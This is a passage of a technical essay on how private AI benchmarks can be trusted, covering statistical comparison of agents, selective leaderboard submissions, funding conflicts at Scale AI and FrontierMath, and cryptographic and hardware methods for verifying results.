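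### The company that runs the model

The developer of an open model publishes the model itself, so many companies can run it and sell access. Epoch AI kept the test fixed, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the company running the model. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which describes Epoch AI's chart, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others.

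The providers were all nominally serving the same model, but some rejected requests when busy, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before their advertised limits. In one case, the setting for how long the model should reason did not reach the provider correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. It does not normally do that for published scores, so a careful tester would see smaller differences between providers.

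Secrecy makes this problem harder to avoid. Evaluators can use the developer's own service as a reference, but Epoch AI points out that it often has weaker data security than third-party services, so they may prefer not to send private tasks to it. That leaves them with third-party services, where Epoch AI found these errors. A developer that notices its model's score is too low can rerun a public benchmark but not a private one. The holder of a private benchmark can at least publish how many responses failed, came back empty or were cut off, without revealing anything about the tasks.

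### Two agents on the same 276 tasks

Suppose a holder has kept all the conditions equal and run two invented agents once each on the same 276 private tasks. It publishes only the totals: A passed 166 and B passed 150. The gap is 5.8 percentage points. From the totals, a reader can calculate the gap's standard error only as if each agent had taken its own random set of tasks:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.601 \times 0.399 + 0.543 \times 0.457}{276}} \approx 0.042$$

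The 95% margin is 8.2 points. A may be better than B, but the totals are also compatible with B being slightly better.

This calculation wastes information. If A and B tend to pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, an unusually hard selection of tasks lowers both scores and affects the gap much less. Suppose that the item-level results are as follows:

| | B passed | B failed |
|---|---|---|
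| A passed | 140 | 26 |
| A failed | 10 | 100 |

The agents had the same result on 240 tasks, so the gap comes entirely from the other 36. If *a* is the number of tasks that only A solved and *b* the number that only B solved, the standard error for paired results is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{276}\sqrt{36 - \frac{16^2}{276}} \approx 0.021$$

The margin is now 4.2 points, and the interval for the gap is 1.6 to 10.0 points, which excludes zero. Miller calls this improvement "free" because it requires no additional runs, but it does require the holder to release results by task, or at least the numbers 26 and 10.

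Those numbers cannot be calculated from the totals, which give only the difference between *a* and *b*, 16. The paired margin would be 2.8 points if A had solved everything that B solved, and 10.9 points if their successes had overlapped as little as possible. If B alone solved 26 or more tasks, the 5.8-point gap would not be distinguishable from zero.

Readers also need to know which tasks share a repository. Pairing removes the effect of a repository's general difficulty, but A may be especially good at the programming language that one startup uses. If the differences between A's and B's results correlate at 0.1 within 18 repositories of equal size, the margin of error grows to about 6.6 points, and the gap could again be due to chance, as it could with a correlation of only 0.07.

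Dan and colleagues' results include a real case where pairing matters. Kimi K3 solved 97.7% of 642 tasks in OpenCode and 96.0% in Pi. From the totals alone, the gap is 1.7 points, plus or minus 1.9. Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks only in OpenCode and 6 only in Pi, and comparing the results task by task reduces the margin of error to 1.5 points, less than the gap.

But this was one of nine such comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to about 4%. With that correction, Kimi K3's difference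 would not be statistically significant. The model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds, and those differences would still be significant.

The 14 scores on SWE-bench Pro's commercial split form 91 pairs. A reader who picks out the most striking gap among them should require much stronger evidence than a reader who chose two models to compare before seeing the scores.

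### The best of many submissions

All these calculations assume that the holder publishes every result. Suppose instead that a developer submits several copies of exactly the same agent under different names, and only the best score appears. Suppose also that the private tasks range evenly from ones the agent never solves to ones it always solves. Over many runs it would average 50%, but a single run on 276 tasks has a standard deviation *σ* of about 2.5 points. For *k* copies, the expected best score is approximately

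$$50\% + c_k\,\sigma$$

where *c*<sub>k</sub> is the average maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The published score would therefore average 51.4%, 53.8% or 54.9%. With 27 copies, the agent would appear about 5 points better than an identical rival whose developer submitted it once, even if the holder had graded every run correctly. Pairing would not correct this, because choosing the luckiest run also selects for tasks that this run happened to pass.

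A dispute over this practice arose at Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which one model's chance of beating another depends on the difference in their skill. Its operators, like the holder of a private benchmark, decide who may submit and which scores to publish, although the site mainly tests chat models and gets its prompts from users rather than a fixed corpus.

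Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. They found no private variants from academic labs. Developers could see the private results and release only the best variant, and the other scores stayed off the leaderboard.

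Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much testing several variants raises the best score, but they report the result inconsistently. In one place they say that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. They also submitted real models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

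LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ in skill, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. They also said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several variants, and that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error.

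LMArena is right about the identical copies. With margins of error of about 21 points each, two equal models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. Its estimate of the effect of luck is also plausible. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal models would score roughly 14 points too high.

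Real differences between variants may matter more than luck. The two versions of the larger model were 38 points apart, which is harder to attribute to chance. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is reasonable for someone choosing among released models. It is a less convincing defence of comparisons between developers, because a company that tries 27 variants can outrank one that submits only once, even if the second company's models are better on average. This argument does not depend on trusting the paper's authors, several of whom worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

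According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy in April 2026 still let developers test several variants before a release and see the results privately. If a developer then releases one of them, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

This remedy works for Arena because new votes bring new prompts. The holder of a fixed private corpus could rerun the winning agent, which would remove the luck of a single run. But if the developer had picked that variant because it happened to suit those 276 tasks, the agent would have the same advantage in the rerun, and only new tasks would remove it.

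Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every submitted model's score and limiting each developer to testing, for example, three variants at once. A holder could adopt both rules without revealing any tasks. Publishing every score need not penalise honest mistakes. The developer that asked Scale not to publish its score of 570 out of 731 had found signs of contamination, and Scale could have published the score with a note explaining that.

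### Comparing results from different years

A holder can regularly replace the tasks to guard against leaks, but then each year's scores come from a different test. If the best agent scored 60% last year and this year's best scores 58%, the new tasks may be harder. The simplest way to find out is to run some of the old agents on the new tasks.

Suppose agents that scored 60% on the old version score 50% on the new one, so their odds of success fall from 1.5 to 1. If the change in difficulty affects other agents in the same way, the new agent's odds would have been 1.5 times as high on the old version, where its 58% would have been about 67%. Odds work better here than percentage points, as they do with the public and commercial splits.

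Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, extends this idea to many systems and tests at once. Epoch AI uses it to combine benchmarks into one scale, following a method by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

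*C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability and *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope *α*<sub>b</sub> determines how quickly scores rise with capability. For example, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, but about 35 more on the WeirdML benchmark. A program finds the values of all three quantities that best fit the known scores. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

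The same method can link versions of one benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as separate benchmarks. Each version gets its own difficulty, and models with scores on both connect them. This requires only total scores, so outsiders can also do it for a private benchmark if the holder publishes the same agents' totals on both versions.

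The holder can also link versions by keeping some tasks in both. These common tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard, because a task that every agent solves doesn't show which agent is better. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) adds newly generated test items to a fixed set of common ones, and keeps a common item only if at least one reference model succeeds on it between 20% and 80% of the time.

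Linking assumes that a single number can describe an agent's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but find it a useful simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If a new version of a coding benchmark contains more tasks in the language Go, it may be harder for one agent and easier for another, and no single correction would be right for both. Outsiders can look for this problem by checking whether the linking agents' scores all shift by about the same amount.

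Linking through old agents also assumes that those agents have not changed. The holder must run them with the same scaffold and budget as before, and their providers must still offer the same models. The holder also needs enough old agents to make the link. Anthropic (2026) used its own internal version of Epoch AI's index in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party summary, that version relies mostly on internal benchmarks with few links to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

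The greatest danger with common tasks is a leak, because the holder reuses them and they are therefore the most exposed part of the corpus. If new agents have trained on them, they will do better on the common tasks than on the new ones, and the linking calculation will overestimate the difficulty of the new tasks and adjust the new agents' scores upwards. If the holder published results for each task and kept the same number for each common task every year, outsiders could see whether the common tasks had become unusually easy compared with the rest. They could not tell whether the cause was a leak or real progress on that kind of task, and only the holder can confirm that the common tasks have not changed.

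## Why believe the organisation that holds the corpus?

Outsiders who cannot rerun a test have to decide how far to trust the organisation that ran it. That depends on whether the organisation can build and grade the test correctly, whether it is independent of the companies whose agents it tests, and how it has behaved when something went wrong.

### Competence

An honest holder can still publish wrong scores. Nearly all of the several hundred problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, are secret. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The new version, released on June 12, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

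If all of those errors made the grader reject correct answers, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 58%. Epoch AI had been publishing scores on the benchmark for a year and a half by then. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The original FrontierMath scores were therefore still useful for choosing between models, but they understated how much mathematics AI could do.

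As with SWE-bench Verified, expert review before publication had not caught all the errors. A better sign of competence is whether the holder keeps looking for errors afterwards and reports what it finds. Epoch AI did both, although very few outsiders could have found the errors.

### Selling the training data and running the test

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models on private tests. Its main example is Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating their models. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* likewise advertises both training data and a leaderboard for agents, APEX-Agents.

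The most obvious danger is that a company designs its test to suit the strengths of a paying client. But Bansal and Maini argue that scores can be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. The training data a client buys may contain tasks similar to those in the test. The people who write the training answers may also judge the models' outputs, and they may prefer answers that resemble their own.

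A preference for familiar answers matters less for benchmarks graded by automated tests, such as SWE-bench Pro. The larger concern is that an agent may have trained on similar tasks. Mercor also sells training environments, which are made up of a realistic world, tools and applications, and tasks with programs that check the results. An agent benchmark needs the same components. A developer that bought such environments could improve its agent's score on the seller's private benchmark without seeing a test task, and neither company would have broken any rule.

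### An experiment with two simulated companies

Bansal and Maini tested how much a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for two companies' annotators, because the two models had nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of an open Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Claude's. Both copies answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer to every query.

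| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The judges' preferences differ by 11.6 percentage points, too much to put down to chance on about 800 queries. Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges are biased, and calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. But both figures are the same difference of 93 answers (407 − 314 and 489 − 396) divided by different totals. The experiment measures how much the judges disagree, but cannot show how much each contributes to the disagreement. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude was biased, but if the model trained on Claude's answers deserved to win 61% of the time, Claude was neutral and GPT-4o was biased.

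It is also unclear how well the result carries over to human annotators. One AI model wrote all the answers on each side, in one recognisable style, but a real company employs many annotators, who write differently and may share fewer preferences. Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in Scale's actual rankings. That is only mildly reassuring, because a bias of a few points would be hard to notice in a ranking that nobody can check.

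A paper co-written by Maini proposes that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to the developers they test. It also proposes that they separate the staff who work on training data from those who run evaluations, as banks must do with some of their divisions. Maini is affiliated with DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so the authors also have some connection to this market.

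### Scale AI's position

Scale AI presents itself as a neutral third party. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) introduced the SEAL rankings, which are based on private datasets. Scale funded and developed these datasets itself and said they "can't be gamed". It planned to have outside organisations help review the work. The same announcement offered developers a Scale product for evaluating and improving their models.

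Scale also set a strict rule against leaks. Once a developer had had a model tested on a leaderboard's prompts, its later models could not normally be added. If Scale made an exception, for example for a major launch, it would grey out the model's entry and note the risk. SWE-bench Pro's commercial split, which Scale launched the following year, has scores for successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Scale must have treated the later models as exceptions or stopped applying the rule. The rule also does not address the conflict that Bansal and Maini describe, because a customer can benefit from similar training data without having seen the test.

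In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. Meta had been a customer since 2019, and Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that Meta would get no preferential access, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). In Scale's statement, *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) write that Meta will not see Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential information, and that people with a conflict of interest may have to recuse themselves. The statement is mainly about customers' data and doesn't mention the leaderboards.

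The question became more pressing when Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 took first place on both SWE-bench Pro leaderboards. The published scores show no sign of favouritism. If Meta had seen the secret commercial tasks, its model should have done unusually well on them compared with the public ones, but the gap between its scores on the two sets was about average for the 2026 models. Outsiders can also rerun the public test. A modest advantage on the commercial tasks could still go unnoticed, and only Scale could rule it out.

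### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI researches AI and isn't in the business of selling training data, but its independence came into question too. When it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models scored below 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

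A post on LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know this. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email or use online editing tools, so that nothing would leak. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the benchmark, that OpenAI had access to much of it, and that there was a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems.

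In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the partnership publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Under the contract, Epoch AI could have told the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it admitted that it should have done so systematically.

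These terms let a company whose models were being tested veto any outside audit of the problems. Only the solutions to the set of 50 were withheld from OpenAI, although Besiroglu's reply had called the set "unseen-by-OpenAI". This is fairly weak protection, because a typical problem takes an expert several hours and OpenAI could easily have paid mathematicians to solve all 50. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticised the messages about this set as muddled.

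Some commenters on LessWrong thought that the promise not to train on the problems did not address the main advantage of having them. A developer with the problems and answers can test hundreds of experimental models on them and keep the changes that raise the score, which is the kind of repeated testing that Blum and Hardt analysed. Other developers could not test their models this way on FrontierMath.

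### Two scores for o3

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI said its result might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a better scaffold or more computing power, or because OpenAI tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

The different problem sets cannot fully explain the difference in scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set includes the smaller one, those 45 answers would give 15.5% on 290 problems even if the model failed all the others. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in December, reports that OpenAI confirmed the public version was a different model with less computing power for each task.

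According to Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, OpenAI had also announced two scores for o3 in December, one of about 10% or lower and one of 25% or higher. The lower score is close to Epoch AI's later result. Most readers heard only the higher one, and Glazer said that Epoch AI did not know what set-up had produced it. So there is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, but people who expected the product to solve a quarter of the problems were misled. Epoch AI published a score 15 points below the one its funder, OpenAI, had advertised.

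A later result tests more directly whether access helped. FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, had 48 private problems in 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI had 28 of them with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the statements and solutions of the other 20. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that were held back (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). Contamination would produce the opposite pattern. However, if the eight solved problems had been spread at random across the 48, five or more would have fallen among the 20 about 18% of the time, so the numbers are too small to rule out a modest advantage from access.

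Epoch AI still discloses on FrontierMath's web page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI alone owns its newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of problems no mathematician has solved. A program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. Anyone may buy access to the verifiers, though OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026.

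A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes, which could give it a considerable advantage over its rivals. But this benchmark has no answer key to leak, and mathematicians can confirm a solution themselves, so readers need little trust in Epoch AI to believe a success.

### What a holder's record is worth

An organisation with no known scandals may be reliable, or its mistakes may have stayed hidden. FrontierMath's funding became a public issue because an acknowledgement appeared in a paper and a contractor complained. Most errors in a secret answer key would never become public that way.

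Disclosures that could hurt the holder are better evidence. Epoch AI embarrassed itself by reporting that 42% of its benchmark problems needed fixing, and it risked annoying its funder by publishing o3's lower score. A dishonest holder would have had good reason to hide both. But Epoch AI also concealed OpenAI's role for as long as its contract required. Its record is good evidence that it reports its measurements honestly, but weaker evidence that it will always tell outsiders who else has access to the problems.

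### Private content with public design

Truong and colleagues use the SAT to illustrate the ideal of keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public, which is meant to earn trust without revealing the content. They compare how five tests handle this.

| Test | What stays private | What is public | Their rating of trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Live questions | Specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Not rated |
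| NIST's face recognition tests | Test images, often even after the evaluation | Protocols, results and analyses of errors, including demographic bias | High |
| Scale's SEAL | Datasets and thresholds | Broad task categories and general methods | Moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users, until after the vote | Rating method, rules and voting data | Medium to high |
| Stanford's HELM | Some medical items | Nearly everything else, including prompts, outputs and scoring code | High |

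None of the AI benchmarks fully matches their ideal. HELM has the most open design, but models can train on its questions. SEAL protects its questions well but publishes too little for outsiders to judge what the scores mean. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new prompts, but developers can tune their models to its fixed rating method, and selective submission can distort the ranking. Truong and colleagues say Chatbot Arena releases all its prompts and votes, but Bansal and Maini say it has released only part of its data.

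The ratings are Truong and colleagues' own judgements, and they do not clearly show that trust comes from public design. Truong and colleagues rate the openness of NIST's design as only moderate, yet they give NIST the same high rating for trust as HELM. They attribute this largely to NIST being a government institute with no commercial stake in the results. Scale publishes somewhat less about its design, but the greater difference is that it sells services to the companies it ranks. A neutral organisation may therefore earn more trust than a company with paying clients, even if both publish equally good documentation.

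Truong and colleagues also warn that secrecy protects a human exam better than an AI test. A student who takes the SAT remembers few of the questions and is unlikely to spread them widely. But an AI company could store an exact copy of every question it is sent, without the coordination a group of students would need to memorise one question each. Truong and colleagues conclude that an AI benchmark needs stricter protection than the SAT, with limits on repeated exposure and a regular supply of new questions.

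### How hiding the rules can reduce gaming

Truong and colleagues also use economic theory to defend secrecy. They treat testing as a game in which the holder first chooses how to score systems and the developer then decides where to put its effort. If the developer knows exactly what will be scored, it can neglect everything else.

Uncertainty can change this, as an invented example shows. A holder scores agents on completing tasks and on avoiding harmful side effects. A developer has ten units of effort, each of which adds one point to either score. If the holder announces that completing tasks counts for 80%, the developer puts all its effort there and gets a weighted score of 8.

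Now suppose the holder says that one of the two will count for 80%, without saying which. Putting all the effort into one gives a score of either 8 or 2, which averages 5. Dividing it equally always gives 5. A developer that dislikes risk will therefore work on both. Announcing equal weights would not achieve this, because every division of effort would then score 5, and the developer could put everything into whichever was easier.

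Truong and colleagues take this idea from the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer, who showed in 2018 that such uncertainty can work better than any open scoring rule. Their result requires that the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the holder which goals are easier for it. In their scheme, the holder announces both possible sets of weights and hides only which one it will use, so most of the design can be public.

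Other theoretical models in the same literature show that secrecy can backfire. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a scoring rule can make it less accurate if its designer does not know what the people being scored believe about it. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that people who share information can work out more of a hidden rule than others and so gain more from it. A large AI company that has submitted many models has a similar advantage over a newcomer. Truong and colleagues did not test any of these theoretical models on real AI developers, so the theory explains how secrecy could reduce gaming but not how much it does.

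### Full openness or full secrecy

Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a benchmark can conceal bias and gives whoever has privileged access an advantage, as FrontierMath's terms did for OpenAI. When a benchmark is open, anyone can look for faults. A LessWrong user reported serious problems in SWE-bench Pro's public tasks months before OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. Supporters would keep adding new tasks to deal with contamination. OpenAI Evals, a public collection launched in 2023, invited anyone to contribute tests and offered early access to GPT-4 in return for good ones.

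The main difficulty with full openness is cost. One commenter on LessWrong roughly estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and a published replacement might be contaminated within a year. Volunteers can reduce the expense, but Truong and colleagues point out that volunteers tend to write many tests for some subjects and few for others. Full openness is therefore most practical where a program can generate new tasks cheaply, and hardest to sustain where an expert needs days to write each task.

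Supporters of full secrecy care more about whether a score reflects real ability than whether others can rerun the test, because models can memorise almost anything that becomes public. The strongest argument for hiding even the test's design is that a developer can use a detailed description of it to build thousands of practice tasks. If Scale published exactly how it turns startups' code into tests, for example, an AI company could buy similar code and train on tasks of the same form.

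Such practice is harmless if it makes the agent better at real programming, but misleading if it only teaches the agent what Scale's tests check. Outsiders need to know the design to tell which is more likely. If they knew neither the tasks nor the design, they would not know what a score of 60% measured. Truong and colleagues therefore reject both extremes, and they are right that publishing a benchmark's purpose and evidence does little harm compared with publishing its answers.

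But FrontierMath shows that their compromise isn't enough by itself. Epoch AI kept most of the problems private and published the benchmark's purpose, its grading procedure and some sample problems. None of this revealed that OpenAI had the solutions or that 42% of the problems contained errors. Outsiders couldn't learn about OpenAI's access without knowing who owned the problems and who could see them, and they couldn't learn about the errors unless somebody without a stake in the benchmark was allowed to inspect the problems.

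## Can a result be verified without publishing the corpus?

An independent inspector can read a holder's tasks but cannot tell from reading them whether they are the ones the agents were given last month. Cryptography can verify this with little computation. Methods that need more computation can also prove that a particular model produced particular answers, while keeping both the model and the tasks secret.

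### A fingerprint of every task

Before testing starts, the holder can publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the tasks without revealing them:

1. For each task, the holder packs everything that affects the score into one file, including the instructions, environment, tests, answer key and pass threshold.
2. It adds a long random string, called a salt, and applies a hash function such as SHA-256. This turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code.
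3. It joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single code remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final code is its root.
4. It publishes the root somewhere it cannot edit later. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a blockchain for a similar scheme that covers benchmark scores.

To show later that a task has not changed, the holder reveals the task, its salt and one neighbouring code from each level of the tree. Anyone can then recompute the root. Under the formal definition in *PrivaDE* (2025), a tree of *n* items requires log₂ *n* neighbouring codes, rounded up, which is nine for the 276 commercial tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

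*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the salt hides the content. Without it, an outsider could hash guesses at a short answer key until one matched. The holder cannot swap a task afterwards unless it can find two files with the same hash, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for SHA-256.

Publishing the root of a hash tree built from the tasks takes almost no effort and works as well for an agent's environment as for a single question. But it proves only that the tasks existed in this form when the benchmark's holder published the root. The holder might still have graded them wrongly, or committed to 400 tasks and reported results for only the 276 that suited it. The holder can rule out such selective reporting by publishing the number of tasks and a verdict for every position in the tree.

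Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, published such a commitment for 1,200 secret test items on medical physics, each with a single answer. After testing 12 models, Nusrat discovered that the commitment had preserved some faulty items along with the sound ones. The faulty items, on radiation shielding, misstated the governing report or left a point open. The grader had marked only nine of the four best models' answers wrong, and four of those nine followed the report. Nusrat kept the original grading and disclosed the problem.

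### Opening tasks at random

To learn whether the tasks are sound, somebody has to read them, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose a share *f* of the tasks is faulty. A randomly drawn task is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one faulty task is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k$$

If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro's public split, ten random tasks will include at least one broken task with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. To find the sample size for a chosen probability *P*, solve for *k*:

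$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

For a fault rate of 5% and a probability of 95%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 tasks. It slightly overstates the number for a small corpus because it allows repeat draws, which an auditor would not make. If 14 of 276 tasks were faulty, 52 tasks would be enough.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) combines sampling with commitments. The holder commits to every task, the auditor picks random positions, and the holder opens the tasks at those positions. The auditor must do the picking, and only after the holder has committed, because a holder who knew the positions in advance could put its best tasks there. Burkert and colleagues release ten to twenty sample grammar items per language. These show readers what the items look like, but because they were never part of the live test, they are little help in estimating how many live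 items are faulty.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who notices only half of them would need 119 tasks instead of 59. Finding one broken task is much easier than measuring how many there are. If an auditor read 100 of the 276 commercial tasks and judged 30 to be broken, the estimated share in the whole set would be 30%, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. This would take 200 hours at two hours per task, the rate for repairs to the public split. The grouping of tasks by repository does not widen this margin of error, because the auditor is sampling from a fixed list and not drawing conclusions about other repositories.

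Sampling works for agent benchmarks if the auditor gets the complete environments, although Rajore and colleagues describe the procedure without reporting an audit. Sampling also reveals tasks to the auditor. A holder that treated 59 opened tasks as leaked would lose more than a fifth of the commercial split, so it would probably prefer an auditor bound to confidentiality. A dishonest holder could also show the auditor a good set of tasks and test the models on a worse one. Rajore and colleagues point out that preventing this requires linking the commitment to the test itself.

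### Releasing tasks after they retire

A holder can also publish a task once it no longer needs it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an occasional exam that works this way. The organisers would publish the rules in advance but keep even the types of task secret, and developers would have to submit a fixed version of their system before the organisers revealed the problems. One organisation would run all the systems in the same way, then publish the tasks and the testing software.

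After the release, outsiders can inspect the tasks, regrade saved answers and try to reproduce the scores. An earlier commitment lets them confirm that these are the original tasks. This is the most thorough check available without special technology, and it suits agents as well as chatbots. But it comes late, perhaps after customers have chosen a product and the provider has withdrawn the model. It also can't be used for material that must stay private, such as the startups' code.

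If the holder of a benchmark chooses which tasks to retire at random, reviewers can use the retired tasks to estimate how many of the remaining ones are faulty. For example, if the holder retires 92 of 276 tasks this way and careful reviewers find them all sound, the reviewers can be 95% confident that no more than seven of the remaining 184 are faulty. They can't make this calculation if the holder retires its oldest tasks or those it suspects are broken.

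Results on retired tasks are also weak evidence about newly written replacements. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) note that it is hard to keep old and new items equally difficult. The problem arose even in their own benchmark, which seemed to avoid it by using Caesar ciphers. These ciphers move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In December 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o handled 82% of ordinary English texts correctly with a shift of three places but only 40% with a shift of six. Musawi and Lu attribute the difference to the many three-place examples online.

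Tasks generated by a computer program are a partial exception. Nusrat can produce a new test set from the same program by changing a secret key, so a retired set would show fairly well what the next one contains. It would also show which mistakes to expect, since a fault in the program recurs in every set until someone fixes it.

### Running the test inside trusted hardware

None of these methods stops a model's provider from seeing the tasks during the test. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly. One solution is to bring the model and the tasks together on a computer that neither owner can look into. Some processors and graphics chips offer a protected mode, called an enclave, that makes this possible:

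1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, with a key that never leaves the hardware.
2. The chip hashes the software that it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key from the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer and the holder each compare the attestation with the software they agreed on. If it matches, they send in the model and the tasks in encrypted form.
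4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public record, an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset. Anyone can later check that the score belongs to that combination. An enclave can also check the tasks against the holder's earlier commitment, to confirm that the tested tasks are the ones that were audited.

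Rajore and colleagues measured the cost on Nvidia H100 chips. For the language model Llama2-7B on 5,153 test items, they compared an ordinary trusted machine with an enclave and with secure computation, a purely mathematical method:

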